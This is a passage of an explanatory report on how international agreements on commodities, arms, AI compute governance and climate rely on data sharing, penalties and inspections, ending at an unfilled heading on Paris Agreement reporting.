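Neither institution is neutral. The World Bank spent years urging developing countries to dismantle their marketing boards. The South Centre, a research organisation that developing countries set up, blames that advice for leaving farmers exposed to falling prices. But both agree that the controls are gone. The World Bank's *From cartels to cooperation in agriculture and metals markets*, by two of the review's authors, says that many agreements left "something useful behind", namely bodies that monitor markets and share data. It calls these bodies industry associations, but the members of the grain, coffee and cocoa organisations are governments.

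### Wheat

In 1933 nine wheat exporters and twelve importers agreed to limit trade and the area planted. The agreement broke down within a year. Argentina had a very large crop and exceeded its export quota, and the members had no good way to monitor one another.

The 1949 agreement instead relied on the promised maximum and minimum prices described earlier. Five exporters and 36 importers joined. The maximum was $1.80 a bushel, and the minimum started at $1.50 and fell to $1.20 by the fourth year. Market prices were mostly above the maximum in those years, so importers got wheat for less than the market price. When exporters asked in 1953 for a maximum of $2.05, Britain, the largest importer, refused to join the new agreement.

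Governments tried again in 1967 with higher minimum prices, but wheat soon became plentiful and exporters sold it below the minimums. In 1971 the negotiators couldn't agree on any prices and signed a treaty without them. Wheat prices more than doubled over the next few years, and importers had no promised maximum to protect them.

The wheat organisation, now called the International Grains Council, has operated for more than fifty years since its price commitments ended. Its aims under the Grains Trade Convention of 1995, which covers more countries than the earlier treaties did, are cooperation, open market information and freer trade.

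### Sugar

Sugar exporters lost their quotas three times and got them back twice. They first lost them in the early 1960s, when Cuba, newly shut out of the American market, wanted a much larger quota and the other exporters wouldn't give up theirs. The 1968 agreement restored quotas. In 1973 the members could agree only on a treaty for statistics and meetings, but in 1977 they negotiated quotas again. A statistics-only period can therefore be temporary, as coffee's also was in the 1970s.

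The 1977 agreement aimed to keep the price between 11 and 21 cents a pound. When the price fell below 13 cents, the members cut total quotas by 5 percent. They made further cuts of 5 percent at 12 cents and at 11.5 cents. Above 15 cents they had to suspend the quotas altogether.

The European Community never joined. It guaranteed its farmers a high price for sugar and sold the surplus abroad. According to the World Bank, by 1978 the Community had gone from importing sugar to being the largest net exporter. It said it would have preferred a buffer stock, an argument Gilbert called disingenuous.

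Suppose that importers need 20 million tonnes and countries outside the agreement supply 3 million, which leaves 17 million for members. If the outsiders raise their exports to 5 million, members must cut theirs to 15 million, or by about 12 percent, to keep the total the same. The outsiders then sell more at a price supported by cuts that only the members make.

The quotas also covered only part of the trade. Much of the world's sugar moved under special arrangements, such as those between European countries and their former colonies. The United States and the Community also protected their own growers, which left a smaller open market for the quotas to influence.

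Talks on new sugar quotas failed in 1983 and 1984. A series of administrative agreements followed, the latest in 1992. The European Union belongs to the 1992 agreement, which requires it to pay dues and supply figures but not to reduce its exports.

### Cocoa

Six cocoa exporters set quotas in 1964 but abandoned them after a year because of a bumper crop. The 1972 cocoa agreement had quotas and a buffer stock of up to 250,000 tonnes. Prices stayed above the agreed range for the next seven years, so the stock's manager bought no cocoa.

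The 1980 agreement dropped the quotas and relied on the buffer stock alone. The United States, the largest consumer, and Ivory Coast, the largest exporter, both stayed out, so the stock was short of money. The 1986 agreement inherited 100,000 tonnes of cocoa and had room for 150,000 more. In January 1988, after the manager had bought half of that, the members lowered the price range. He bought the other half by the end of February, which filled the stock at 250,000 tonnes, about six weeks of world consumption.

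A buffer stock can succeed only if low prices recover before the money runs out. The South Centre cites a study by Cashin and colleagues (1999) of how long price shocks lasted between 1957 and 1998. Half of a typical shock faded in 43 months for rubber and in 8 to 18 years for sugar and mild coffee, while shocks to cocoa and tin prices appeared to be permanent. On those figures, the cocoa manager could have held the floor price only by buying almost indefinitely. The members could have kept lowering the floor instead, but Gilbert pointed out that producers lose interest in an agreement that only follows the market down.

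The South Centre dates the end of cocoa's controls to 1988, when buying for the buffer stock stopped. The World Bank dates it to 1993, when a new agreement dropped the buffer stock. The cocoa organisation then sold about 230,000 tonnes over four and a half years. Like the rubber organisation, it had a large stock to sell, but it didn't have bank debts like the tin council's, and it survived. The World Bank still uses the cocoa organisation's harvest estimates.

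### Bodies designed to collect figures

Governments formed the International Lead and Zinc Study Group (ILZSG) in 1959, and similar groups for nickel and copper followed in the early 1990s. None of the three can restrict supply. They keep costs down by sharing a headquarters in Lisbon. ILZSG's *Meetings and Events* lists meetings of the nickel and copper groups there on consecutive days in October 2026.

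The lead and zinc group (ILZSG) publishes regular statistics and forecasts. In April 2026 it predicted that the world would use 19,000 tonnes more zinc that year than it produced (Anil, 2026, *ILZSG sees world lead market surplus, zinc market deficit in 2026*, Reuters). By August, it had counted a surplus of 120,000 tonnes for the first half of the year (ILZSG, 2026). The second half could still reverse that, but the predicted shortage was only about 0.1 percent of yearly demand, which is probably smaller than the errors in the figures.

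Agreeing on what counts as refined zinc is a coordination problem. Reporting stocks is harder, because a government that plans to buy or sell a lot of a commodity may do better if other traders don't know how much it holds.

Six international organisations began pooling monthly oil figures in 2001. The International Energy Forum (IEF), which has more than 70 producing and consuming countries as members, now runs this work as the Joint Organisations Data Initiative. The World Bank notes that submissions "have become limited". A country can stop sending figures without leaving the forum, so the membership list may not reveal a decline in participation.

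The G20 countries created the Agricultural Market Information System in 2011, after two sharp rises in food prices. Governments had made those rises worse by banning exports, and the founders hoped that better information would prevent panic. The system covers wheat, maize, rice and soybeans, and includes a forum where officials can consult quickly when markets are unstable.

### Whether the figures change decisions

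The strongest evidence for the agricultural system comes from the summer of 2012. Drought cut the American maize harvest by about 13 percent, and maize prices reached a record. Russia also had a poor wheat harvest but did not ban exports, as it had in 2010. The G20 countries considered an emergency meeting and decided they didn't need one. Better information may have helped, but rice was plentiful that year, which would have calmed governments anyway. India takes part in the system, but it still banned most wheat exports in May 2022 after a heatwave. Its government was worried about prices at home, which world statistics couldn't resolve.

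There is firmer evidence for a national source of statistics. Isengildina-Massa and colleagues (2008) studied how the US Department of Agriculture's monthly crop reports affected implied volatility, the size of future price swings that traders expect, judging by option prices. It fell after a report by an average of 0.7 percentage points for maize and 0.8 for soybeans, so the reports calmed the market slightly. The department also has its own surveys and a long-established reputation, while an international body depends largely on what governments send it.

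The figures those governments report can be badly wrong. In 2018 China raised its figures for a decade of maize harvests. The US Department of Agriculture then raised its estimate of world maize stocks in a single month from about 160 million tonnes to more than 300 million. The earlier official figures had missed nearly half of the world's stored maize.

Oil is a clearer case of information changing a decision, but the information came from the market. In the early 1980s the Organization of the Petroleum Exporting Countries (OPEC) set official prices, and some members secretly sold for less. According to the World Bank, these discounts became obvious as more traders published the prices of individual cargoes, and OPEC gave up official pricing. Saudi Arabia had also stopped holding back its output in 1985, and by April 1986 oil cost less than $8 a barrel.

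The World Bank recommends better data as a more durable protection than price controls. It says that data sharing has helped make markets more stable, but doesn't estimate by how much.

### The American memorandum of January 2026

On 7 January 2026, after a review of all American memberships and treaties that he had ordered eleven months earlier, Trump signed a memorandum directing the United States to withdraw from 66 international bodies. The memorandum, published in the Federal Register as *Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* (2026), lists 35 bodies outside the United Nations and 31 within it. Trump directed government departments to act "as soon as possible". For the UN bodies, withdrawal meant ending participation or funding as far as the law allowed.

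Several of the 66 mainly collect or exchange information. They include the International Cotton Advisory Committee (ICAC), the lead and zinc group, the energy forum and the UN arms register. The list also includes the International Tropical Timber Organization, the UN climate convention, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change and UNCTAD, which took over the tin council's statistics. The rest range from a highway research forum to an agreement against piracy in Asia.

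According to *US presidency* (Farand, 2026), the administration called the bodies "wasteful, ineffective, and harmful". That doesn't explain the choice of bodies very well, because the United States also belonged to the copper study group and the International Grains Council, which do much the same work as the lead and zinc group but are not on the list.

The United States left the Freedom Online Coalition, a group of governments that promotes human rights on the internet, simply by sending a letter to its Swiss chair on 10 February (Freedom Online Coalition 2026). Its position in the International Lead and Zinc Study Group (ILZSG) stayed unclear for longer. ILZSG still listed the United States as a member that month. Its August figures covered American mines, but such figures can come from companies or published sources as well as from a government.

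The cotton committee, founded in 1939, has had the most visible trouble. It cancelled a full meeting in Tanzania in 2025 and met in Bremen at short notice in March 2026. According to the minutes (ICAC, 2026), unpaid dues were straining its finances, and several members remained suspended for not paying. Australia complained that this was reducing what the staff could do. When Türkiye asked about the American withdrawal, the staff said there were signs that the United States might reconsider. They expected the finances to take 6 to 15 months to stabilise.

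The memorandum can't be the only cause of the committee's difficulties, because unpaid dues were a persistent problem. Its statistical work has continued and grown. ICAC reported in March that it had turned its Cotton Data Book into an annual publication and was improving its online data. Its July trade report still covered American exports and forecast a 3 percent rise in 2026–27, according to Textalks' *2026 ICAC report projects world cotton trade to reach 10.3 million tonnes* (2026).

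The energy forum also carried on. An agenda from IEF (2026) shows that it had convened its industry advisers in June to discuss the closure of the Strait of Hormuz and was preparing a ministers' meeting in Riyadh for October. Table.Media's *IPCC* (2026) reported that the climate panel's budget was under significant pressure by the end of March, although its members had made some progress on the budget.

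### Cheap membership and easy exit

Cheap membership helps a body survive because governments save little by leaving, and senior officials usually don't consider doing so. A review of every membership at once removes that protection, because officials then have to justify each body separately and a small statistical group has few defenders.

The group's usefulness may do little to keep members, because a country that leaves can still read the figures it publishes. A member's reasons to keep paying are influence over the work, earlier or fuller access to the figures, and the risk that they would stop without its money. A large member has more reason to worry about that risk, but it also saves the most by leaving.

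When a member leaves, the others must pay more or accept a smaller budget. If its share of the dues was *s*, keeping the same budget raises everyone else's dues by *s* ÷ (1 − *s*):

| Share of dues paid by the member that leaves | Increase for everyone else |
|---|---|
| 10 percent | 11 percent |
| 19 percent | 23 percent |
| 30 percent | 43 percent |
| 50 percent | 100 percent |

The United States paid about 19 percent of the coffee organisation's budget. Without it, the other members' dues would have to rise by about 23 percent to keep the budget the same. That might persuade another member to leave, which would raise the dues again. Organisations usually avoid this by cutting staff. The Paris Call has no dues, so it doesn't face this problem.

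The cotton committee wants to depend less on dues and more on projects, sponsors and carbon-related schemes. That could make it less vulnerable the next time a member withdraws, but it could also reduce trust in its figures, because a sponsor may have an interest in what they show. The committee is already preparing a campaign to promote cotton to governments and brands, which is hard to reconcile with being a neutral source of statistics.

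Countries can threaten to leave even bodies that impose stronger obligations. The International Energy Agency requires most of its members to hold oil stocks equal to 90 days of net imports, and it can coordinate their release in an emergency. In February 2026 the American energy secretary, Chris Wright, threatened to withdraw the United States unless the agency scaled back its climate advocacy and concentrated on energy security, according to Bloomberg's *US Renews Threat to Withdraw From IEA Over Climate Advocacy* (2026). Giordano's *US succeeds in erasing climate from global energy body's priorities* (2026) reports that within days the United States had persuaded the agency to remove climate change from its main priorities.

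The United States bargained with the energy agency but ordered its own withdrawal from the cotton committee and the lead and zinc group. One explanation is that it valued the shared oil stocks and couldn't easily replace them, whereas it could still read most of the statistics without being a member. But the agency is also much larger and better known, so this comparison can't confirm that explanation.

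One advantage of easy exit for these bodies is that a country can return without much negotiation, as the United States once did at the coffee organisation. The Freedom Online Coalition has said it remains open to working with the United States in future.

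## Arms: a register, biological declarations and a treaty without inspections

Governments also report to one another on weapons. Accurate figures can reassure neighbours, but they can also help enemies. The UN Register of Conventional Arms asks countries to report their arms trade but has never limited it. The Biological Weapons Convention bans biological weapons but has no inspectors. New START, a nuclear treaty between the United States and Russia, had strict limits and regular inspections, but the inspections stopped almost six years before the treaty expired.

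### How the arms register works

The UN General Assembly created the register in December 1991, the year after Iraq invaded Kuwait. Governments report how many weapons they exported and imported in the previous calendar year, and name the other country in each deal. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists seven main categories: tanks, armoured vehicles, large artillery, combat aircraft, attack helicopters, warships, and missiles with their launchers. It also asks about small arms. Reporting is voluntary. The founders hoped that governments would notice a dangerous build-up early and show restraint, but they set no limit on what a country could buy.

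Governments may also report what their forces own and what they buy from domestic factories, but few do. Only four reported domestic purchases in 2022 (Holtom, Mensah and Nicolin, 2022, *The Case for Strengthening Transparency in Conventional Arms Transfers*). A country that makes its own tanks can therefore reveal much less than one that imports them.

Each sale should appear in the register twice, once as an export and once as an import. This allows a kind of verification, since neither government controls the other's report. Wezeman (2019), in *Reporting to the United Nations Register of Conventional Arms for 2017*, checked how often the two sides agreed:

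| | Exporters' reports | Importers' reports |
|---|---|---|
| All entries | 306 | 83 |
| Entries that the other side's report should mirror | 81 | 53 |
| Entries that match | 20 | 20 |

Three-quarters of the export entries that should have had a counterpart didn't have one, even though Wezeman counted entries as matching when their numbers differed by up to 25 percent. Many mismatches are probably innocent. Two governments may date a delivery differently or put the same vehicle in different categories. The United States doesn't report weapons it leases to other countries, but those countries often do.

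Some omissions are harder to excuse because the transfers were publicly known. Russian media and the Russian presidential office reported deliveries of up to 15 combat aircraft and up to 15 attack helicopters to Egypt in 2017. Russia left them out of its report, and Egypt didn't file one. The United States omitted 18 attack helicopters for South Korea that American officials had discussed publicly. The register has no inspectors to check whether such omissions are mistakes.

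Cross-checking occasionally works. Australia entered "not declared" for the number of missiles or launchers it had imported from the United States, but the United States reported the number as four. Half of the 306 export entries, however, named an importer that had sent no report.

### Who reports and who doesn't

SIPRI (2015), a peace research institute in Stockholm, counted 85 to 99 reports a year in the 1990s and a peak of 126 for 2001. Wezeman's figure for 2001 is 124, probably because he leaves out the Cook Islands and Niue. Participation then fell by more than half:

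| Reports | Number of countries |
|---|---|
| Covering 2001 | 124 |
| Covering 2013 | 62 |
| Covering 2016 | 45 |
| Covering 2017 | 48 |
| Covering 2021, by September 2022 | 41 |
| Submitted during 2024 | 71 |
| Submitted during 2025 | 75 |

The last two figures come from UNODA (2026). The UN's disarmament yearbook gives only 65 for 2024, perhaps because some governments reported late. Counts by year of submission may include overdue reports, so they aren't strictly comparable with counts by year covered. Still, participation seems to have recovered somewhat, to about 39 percent of UN members.

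Simpler paperwork may explain part of the recovery. Members of the Arms Trade Treaty, a 2013 agreement that sets binding standards for arms exports, must file a similar report every year and can now tick a box to have it passed on to the register. Holtom and colleagues calculated that this would raise the total for 2021 from 40 to 47.

Large exporters have reported much more reliably than large importers. By March 2019, all of the ten largest exporters of 2013–17 except Israel had reported for 2017, so UNODA can estimate that the register captures around 90 percent of the world's arms trade by volume. The quality of the reports varies, though. Russia reported sending 12 combat aircraft to Vietnam in 2021 but didn't name the type, a detail that matters a great deal to Vietnam's neighbours.

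China is the best-known example of a large exporter that stopped reporting to the register. According to the Arms Control Association, an American research organisation, it left in 1998 because the United States had reported arms sales to Taiwan, which China doesn't recognise as a state. China later returned. The January 2026 American memorandum on withdrawals lists the register. An American absence would leave a larger gap than China's did, because the United States was the largest exporter in 2013–17.

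Of the ten largest importers, only India, China and Australia reported for 2017. The other seven were Saudi Arabia, Egypt, the United Arab Emirates, Algeria, Iraq, Pakistan and Vietnam. They bought about a third of the world's imported weapons over the five years, so the register's reports from importers are weakest in regions where a sudden build-up would be most dangerous.

### Why reporting fell

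Most of the fall since 2001 came from countries with nothing to report. A government that neither imported nor exported major weapons is supposed to submit a "nil" return. Holtom and colleagues found that nil returns made up 59 percent of submissions in 2000–03 but 10 percent for 2020. Out of about 120 reports, 59 percent is roughly 70 nil returns, which leaves about 50 countries that declared trade. If about 40 countries reported for 2020, about 4 submitted nil returns and 36 declared trade.

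The loss of nil returns makes a missing report less suspicious than it would be if nearly every country reported. When most countries don't report, a government that is hiding something looks like one that forgot. UNODA now accepts nil returns that stay valid for three years, which should help a little.

The experts who reviewed the register in 2022 blamed a lack of staff, the burden of overlapping reports, and a feeling that the register had little to do with terrorism or organised crime. SIPRI's *Transparency in Armaments in South East Asia* (2024) adds short deadlines, staff turnover and a need for training. Many African governments complained that the register originally left out small arms, the weapons most common in their wars. Most Middle Eastern governments stayed away because they wanted it to cover weapons of mass destruction, which would have pressured Israel to acknowledge its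 presumed nuclear arsenal.

Reporting under the Arms Trade Treaty suggests that a shortage of staff doesn't fully explain why countries fail to report to the register. For 2017, 61 percent of the countries that owed a treaty report had filed one, while only 25 percent of UN members had reported to the register. Eighteen countries reported under the treaty but not to the register, although the two reports cover nearly the same figures. The treaty's legal duty to report probably helped, and its coverage of small arms may have too. Countries that join a treaty on arms exports are also likely to be more willing to report to begin with.

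The legal duty to report still hasn't made governments open. The Stimson Center (2025), an American research institute, found that 22 of the 72 treaty reports for 2024 were available only to other members. Twenty-three members had never filed a report. At least five countries withheld details of weapons they had sent to Ukraine, understandably wanting to keep that information from Russia.

It's hard to find anything that the register changed. The best example of an effect is from 2008, when pirates seized a ship carrying weapons from Ukraine to Kenya. Ukraine had recently reported tank deliveries to Kenya in the register, and investigators found that at least some of the arms had gone on to South Sudan. Ukraine's report gave other governments an official figure to raise with Kenya and allowed a public debate. But much of the exposure came from the hijacking and from journalists, and Holtom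 and colleagues don't suggest that the register prevented any delivery.

### Biological declarations and the Soviet programme

The Biological Weapons Convention took effect in 1975 without an inspectorate. Its members promise never to develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons, though they may study dangerous germs for peaceful purposes. A member that suspects another of breaking this promise can ask for consultations or complain to the UN Security Council, where five countries have a veto.

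In 1986 members of the Biological Weapons Convention agreed to exchange yearly declarations from 1987, and in 1991 they expanded the forms. The declarations now cover high-security laboratories, biological defence programmes, vaccine factories, unusual outbreaks of disease and any past weapons programme. For more than thirty years, fewer than half the members usually sent one. The share reached about half in 2021. Many governments also keep their declarations from the public.

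The Soviet Union helped sponsor the convention, yet it expanded its weapons programme at about the time it joined. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, a network of nominally civilian institutes that employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American intelligence agencies suspected a weapons accident, but they couldn't prove it from abroad. When the declarations began in 1987, the Soviet government filed them without mentioning the programme.

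Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of the institutes, defected to Britain in 1989, 14 years after the convention took effect, and described what Biopreparat was doing. In the earlier fishing example, a delay that long would deter only a government with a discount factor of at least 0.95. American and British experts visited four institutes in January 1991. Thanks to Pasechnik, they knew what to look for, and they saw suspicious equipment, but their hosts still denied everything. President Boris Yeltsin of Russia acknowledged the programme in 1992.

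From 1995 to 2001, governments negotiated a protocol that would have added mandatory declarations, visits to laboratories and investigations of suspected breaches. The negotiations collapsed after the United States rejected the draft in July 2001, arguing that inspectors wouldn't catch a determined cheat but might expose defence work and company secrets.

The American argument had some force. The same fermenter can grow a vaccine one month and a weapon the next, and a small team can clean it in between. The 1991 visits also showed that a host can stonewall inspectors who already know a good deal. But chemical factories have commercial secrets too, and the Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, allows routine inspections and short-notice "challenge" inspections that a member can't refuse. No member requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years, so governments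 may value the right to inspect but be reluctant to use it.

In December 2022 the members of the biological convention set up a working group to strengthen it, including on compliance and verification. They hoped the group would finish by the end of 2025. In December 2024 it could not agree even on less disputed plans for scientific advice and for cooperation on peaceful biology. President Trump told the UN General Assembly in September 2025 that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the convention with an AI verification system. Such a system might spot odd patterns in trade records or scientific papers, but it would still need evidence from inside laboratories, which governments don't currently have to provide.

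The convention has survived for half a century, and participation in the declarations has slowly improved. But it still has no inspectors, and the Soviet case shows that a government could file declarations for years without changing its behaviour. The convention's members are due to review it again by the end of 2027.

### New START after the inspections stopped

New START took effect in February 2011. It limited each country to 700 deployed long-range missiles and heavy bombers and 1,550 deployed strategic warheads, counted as the warheads on those missiles plus one for each bomber. The two governments exchanged detailed data twice a year and notified each other when they moved or changed a missile. Each could carry out up to 18 inspections a year.

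An inspector could choose a missile and count its warheads, which the host had covered to hide their design. The host had declared the number in advance, so a different count would have revealed a false report. Because the inspector chose the missile, the host couldn't prepare one that matched its declaration and misreport the rest.

These checks disappeared in stages:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
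| Spring 2020 | Both countries pause inspections because of COVID-19 |
| October 2021 | The treaty's joint commission holds its last meeting before relations break down |
| August 2022 | Russia refuses to let inspections resume |
| January 2023 | The United States formally accuses Russia of non-compliance |
| February 2023 | Russia suspends its participation but promises to keep to the limits |
| March to June 2023 | The exchange of data and most notifications ends |
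| February 2026 | The treaty expires |

President Vladimir Putin gave Western support for Ukraine as the main reason for the suspension, according to *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024). The United States also promised to keep to the limits. It withheld its own data because Russia had refused to share, and revoked the visas of Russian inspectors in June 2023.

Both countries apparently stayed close to the limits. In its last declaration, for September 2022, Russia reported 1,549 deployed warheads, one below the maximum. The US State Department told Congress in early 2025 that Russia had not gone far beyond the limits in 2024 but may have slightly exceeded the warhead limit during parts of the year. The department could not verify the exact figure.

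The Federation of American Scientists, an independent group, estimated in 2024 that Russia had about 1,510 warheads on its long-range missiles and perhaps 200 more at bomber bases. That total doesn't imply a breach, because the treaty counted each bomber as one warhead however many it could carry. But such estimates build on what Russia declared before 2023, so they become less reliable each year.

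Satellites let the American government be fairly confident about large changes, but not small ones. They can photograph missile silos, submarines in port and bombers on runways, and a new silo takes many months to build. But the images don't show how many warheads a missile carries, so a country could add warheads to existing missiles with much less risk of discovery than if it built new missiles.

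The promises lasted for about three years without inspections, which Chayes and Chayes might count as evidence that governments keep agreements out of habit and interest. Other possible explanations are that Russia was fighting an expensive war and that the United States could have matched a Russian buildup by adding stored warheads to its own missiles. Both countries also had enough weapons to destroy each other, so a few dozen more would have gained either side very little.

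In September 2025 Putin offered to keep to the treaty's limits for a year after it expired if the United States did the same. Trump first called this a good idea, but when the treaty ended on 5 February 2026 he said that experts should negotiate a better one instead of extending it. Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, said a few days later that Russia would observe the old limits as long as the United States did. Russian restraint therefore depends on what Russia believes about American missiles, which its inspectors can no longer examine.

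### What spies and satellites could replace

Intelligence agencies and outside researchers could make up for missing reports to very different degrees:

| | What outsiders could learn anyway | What they could not |
|---|---|---|
| Arms register | Most large sales, from officials, companies and the press | Exact numbers, especially of missiles |
| Biological convention | Suspicious sites and unusual outbreaks | What a laboratory was making |
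| New START | Numbers of silos, submarines and bombers | Warheads on each missile |

The register therefore adds mainly detail and official confirmation. France's report for 2017, for example, gave numbers for more than 600 armoured vehicles it had sent to nine countries, and some of these numbers had not been published before. A member of the biological convention has far more to hide from outsiders and is much less likely to be caught from the air, yet nobody checks its declarations.

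### What writers on AI treaties have concluded

Wasil and colleagues studied five security agreements, including the START treaties and the Biological Weapons Convention, to find lessons for AI. They conclude that any international AI agreement will probably have to rest on verification, because AI could be so valuable strategically. They also expect governments to accept inspections roughly in proportion to how dangerous they think AI is.

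Their own cases suggest that inspectors need help from insiders. An Iranian opposition group exposed Iran's secret nuclear work in 2002, although the International Atomic Energy Agency already had the power to inspect. The agency then sent inspectors, who found that Iran had broken its obligations. Pasechnik similarly revealed what to look for in the Soviet institutes. The Paris Call's confidential channels for employees could provide such warnings about AI, but the Call gives nobody the right to inspect a laboratory after receiving one.

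Wasil and colleagues also warn that an AI agreement would have to adapt quickly. They cite the Wassenaar Arrangement, under which governments coordinate export controls on arms and on civilian goods with military uses. Its members decide by consensus, and critics accuse Russia of blocking updates to the control lists. Members still agreed new controls in December 2024, including some on sub-orbital spacecraft, according to the UNODA yearbook. But AI developers release new models every few months, so even an occasional veto could leave an AI agreement badly out of date.

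Some writers want to copy the nuclear and chemical treaties more directly. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) propose a system for stopping any training run above an agreed amount of computing. Governments would license advanced chips, record who owns them and audit how data centres use them. Some chips might contain a built-in cap. One of them works for PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to advanced AI development, but the group acknowledges that parts of the hardware aren't ready and that governments may lack the political will.

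Its appeal is that chips, like missiles, are physical objects that pass through a limited number of factories. One objection is that AI development is much harder to observe than missiles. Satellite images can show a large data centre, recognisable by its size and cooling equipment, but not whether the chips inside are training a dangerous model or answering customers' questions. In this respect AI is closer to biology, where the same equipment can serve harmless and dangerous purposes. A finished model is also a computer file, which someone can copy to another country far faster than they could move a missile.

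A fixed limit on computing would also quickly become less effective as methods improve. Suppose the limit is 10^25 calculations and developers become three times as efficient each year. After three years they could train an equally capable model with a twenty-seventh as much computing, or about 3.7 × 10^23 calculations. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest that experts regularly lower the limit, but each reduction would bring smaller data centres under inspection, so governments would have to accept more intrusion to get the same protection.

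Defenders of AI treaties can reply that missiles weren't easy to count either until governments agreed to make them so. Under New START, each missile had its own identification number, and covers over the warheads let inspectors count them without learning how they worked. Engineers might similarly design chips or computer logs that prove how much computing a training run used without revealing the model. That would answer much of the objection as long as both sides cooperated.

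Russia's refusal to allow inspections in 2022 shows how quickly such cooperation can end. The United States could still count silos and submarines from space, and a secret build-up large enough to matter would have taken time. If a country expelled inspectors from its data centres, its rivals could still estimate how many chips it had and how much power they used. They would know much less about what it was training, and it might finish a dangerous model before they found out.

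## Climate: from Kyoto's penalties to Paris's reports

Governments deliberately gave up penalties in climate policy. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set binding limits on industrialised countries' greenhouse gas emissions, with a penalty for exceeding them. The Paris Agreement of 2015 covers nearly every country, but each one chooses its own target and reports on its progress. Both treaties were adopted under the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change of 1992.

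### Kyoto's limits and penalties

The Kyoto Protocol limited the emissions of 37 industrialised countries and the European Community from 2008 to 2012. Together, the limits came to about 5 percent below their 1990 emissions. Developing countries, including China, had no limits. The United States signed the protocol in 1998 but never ratified it, as Carbon Brief's *Q&A* recounts.

Each country with a limit received allowances, one for every tonne it could emit over the five years. It could buy more from countries with some to spare, or earn credits by paying for emission cuts elsewhere. By the end it needed enough allowances and credits to cover everything it had emitted.

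The penalties appear in UNFCCC's *Procedures and mechanisms relating to compliance under the Kyoto Protocol* (2001), a text from the convention's secretariat. A committee of twenty had one branch to give advice and another, whose ten members needed legal experience, to enforce the rules. Expert reviewers could start a case by questioning a country's figures, and any member could start one against another. If a country was still over its limit after a final 100 days to buy allowances, the enforcement branch had to do three things:

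1. Deduct 1.3 times the excess from the country's allowance for the next period.
2. Require a plan for meeting the next limit.
3. Stop the country from selling allowances.

Suppose a country was allowed to emit 1,000 million tonnes and emitted 1,100 million. It would lose 130 million tonnes from its next allowance, which might fall from 950 million to 820 million. That deduction covers the 100 million excess plus another 30 million, which works like interest on a loan.

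The penalty was slow to take effect. Reviewers had to check emissions through 2012, and the final 100 days for countries to meet their targets ended only in November 2015. A hearing could then take about eight months. A country that began overshooting in 2008 might have lost its first tonne of emissions allowance in 2016, when the next period was already half over.

The enforcement branch acted faster on bad reporting. In April 2008 it suspended Greece from emissions trading because Greece's system for calculating its emissions didn't meet the rules, and it lifted the suspension that November after Greece fixed the problem. Bulgaria and Romania later lost and regained their trading rights in the same way. Both had surplus allowances to sell, so poor reporting could cost them money. Export stamps had given coffee exporters a similar reason to report.

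### Why the penalty depended on staying in

Canada had promised to cut its emissions to 6 percent below the 1990 level, but by 2010 they were about 17 percent above it. On 12 December 2011 its environment minister, Peter Kent, announced that Canada was leaving the protocol. He said this would save about $14 billion in penalties. Canada had to give notice by the end of that year or remain bound (China Daily, 2011). The withdrawal took effect a year after notice, about two weeks before the first commitment period ended.

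Kyoto's rules didn't include a fine, so the word "penalties" was misleading. Physics Today's *Canada to withdraw from Kyoto Protocol* (2011) describes the same sum, US$13.6 billion, as the cost of meeting Canada's obligations. Canada would presumably have spent most of it on other countries' allowances.

Canada might have left even without the threat of a deduction, so it's hard to show that the penalty drove it out. Kent told Parliament that the government had said since 2006 that it would not implement Kyoto, and that a treaty without commitments from the United States and China "will not work" (IISD (2011)).

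Japan and Russia avoided the penalty without leaving. Both made clear by the end of 2010 that they would not accept limits for a second period, and Japan gave much the same reason as Canada. They kept reporting, but they had no second-period allowance from which the enforcement branch could deduct tonnes. Even a country that wanted a second limit could have bargained for a looser one. In the example above, an allowance of 1,080 million tonnes instead of 950 million would have cancelled the whole deduction.

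The second period, from 2013 to 2020, set limits mainly for the European Union, a few of its neighbours and Australia, which together produced less than 15 percent of world emissions. Too few governments ratified the amendment in time, so it took legal effect only on 31 December 2020, the last day of the period.

Every country that remained bound by its limit through the first period met it, though nine did so only by buying allowances or credits. The penalties achieved less than this record suggests. Canada had left and the United States had never joined, while Russia and much of eastern Europe were far below their limits because their industries had collapsed after 1990. Exporters had a stronger reason to stay in the coffee agreement, because its importing members restricted coffee from countries outside it. Kyoto's members had agreed no such measure against a country that left.

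### What countries owe under Paris

| | Kyoto | Paris |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the target | All members, by negotiation | Each country for itself |
| Who has a target | Industrialised countries | Every member |
| Consequence of missing a target | Deduction at 1.3 times, a plan, no selling of allowances | None |
| Consequence of failing to report | Loss of trading rights | Letters, talks and offers of help |
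| Notice needed to leave | One year | One year |

Members of the Paris Agreement promised to hold warming well below 2°C above pre-industrial levels and to try to limit it to 1.5°C. Every five years each member must submit a new target, which should be more ambitious than its last. It must also pursue policies aimed at meeting the target, but it has no legal duty to meet it.

Every two years each country must also file a transparency report with an inventory of its emissions and an account of its progress, using common tables. The poorest countries and small island states may decide when to report. Officials mostly calculate emissions instead of measuring them. For example, if power stations burn 10 million tonnes of coal and each tonne releases about 2.4 tonnes of carbon dioxide, the inventory shows 24 million tonnes of carbon dioxide.

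Experts from other countries then review the report. More than 300 experts had taken part in 50 completed reviews by the end of 2025, according to EnviroNews Nigeria's *Country reviews strengthen global climate transparency* (2026). Reviewers can catch a wrong formula or a missing industry, but they can only partly verify the report because they depend largely on the country's own fuel statistics. In 2015 China raised its coal consumption figures for some earlier years by as much as 17 percent. Satellites can now detect large methane leaks, which gives outsiders some evidence outside governments' control.

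Governments also question one another about their reports in public sessions. Every five years they hold a global stocktake, which compares their combined efforts with the temperature goals. They completed the first in 2023 and are due to finish the second in 2028. The stocktake doesn't assign the shortfall to individual countries, so a government can agree that the world should do more without accepting that its own country should.

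When a country fails to submit a target or report, a compliance committee writes to its government, asks what went wrong and offers advice. UNFCCC's *Paris Agreement Implementation and Compliance Committee* (2026) describes the committee as "non-adversarial and non-punitive". It has no authority over whether a target is ambitious enough or whether a country meets it.

### Who has reported

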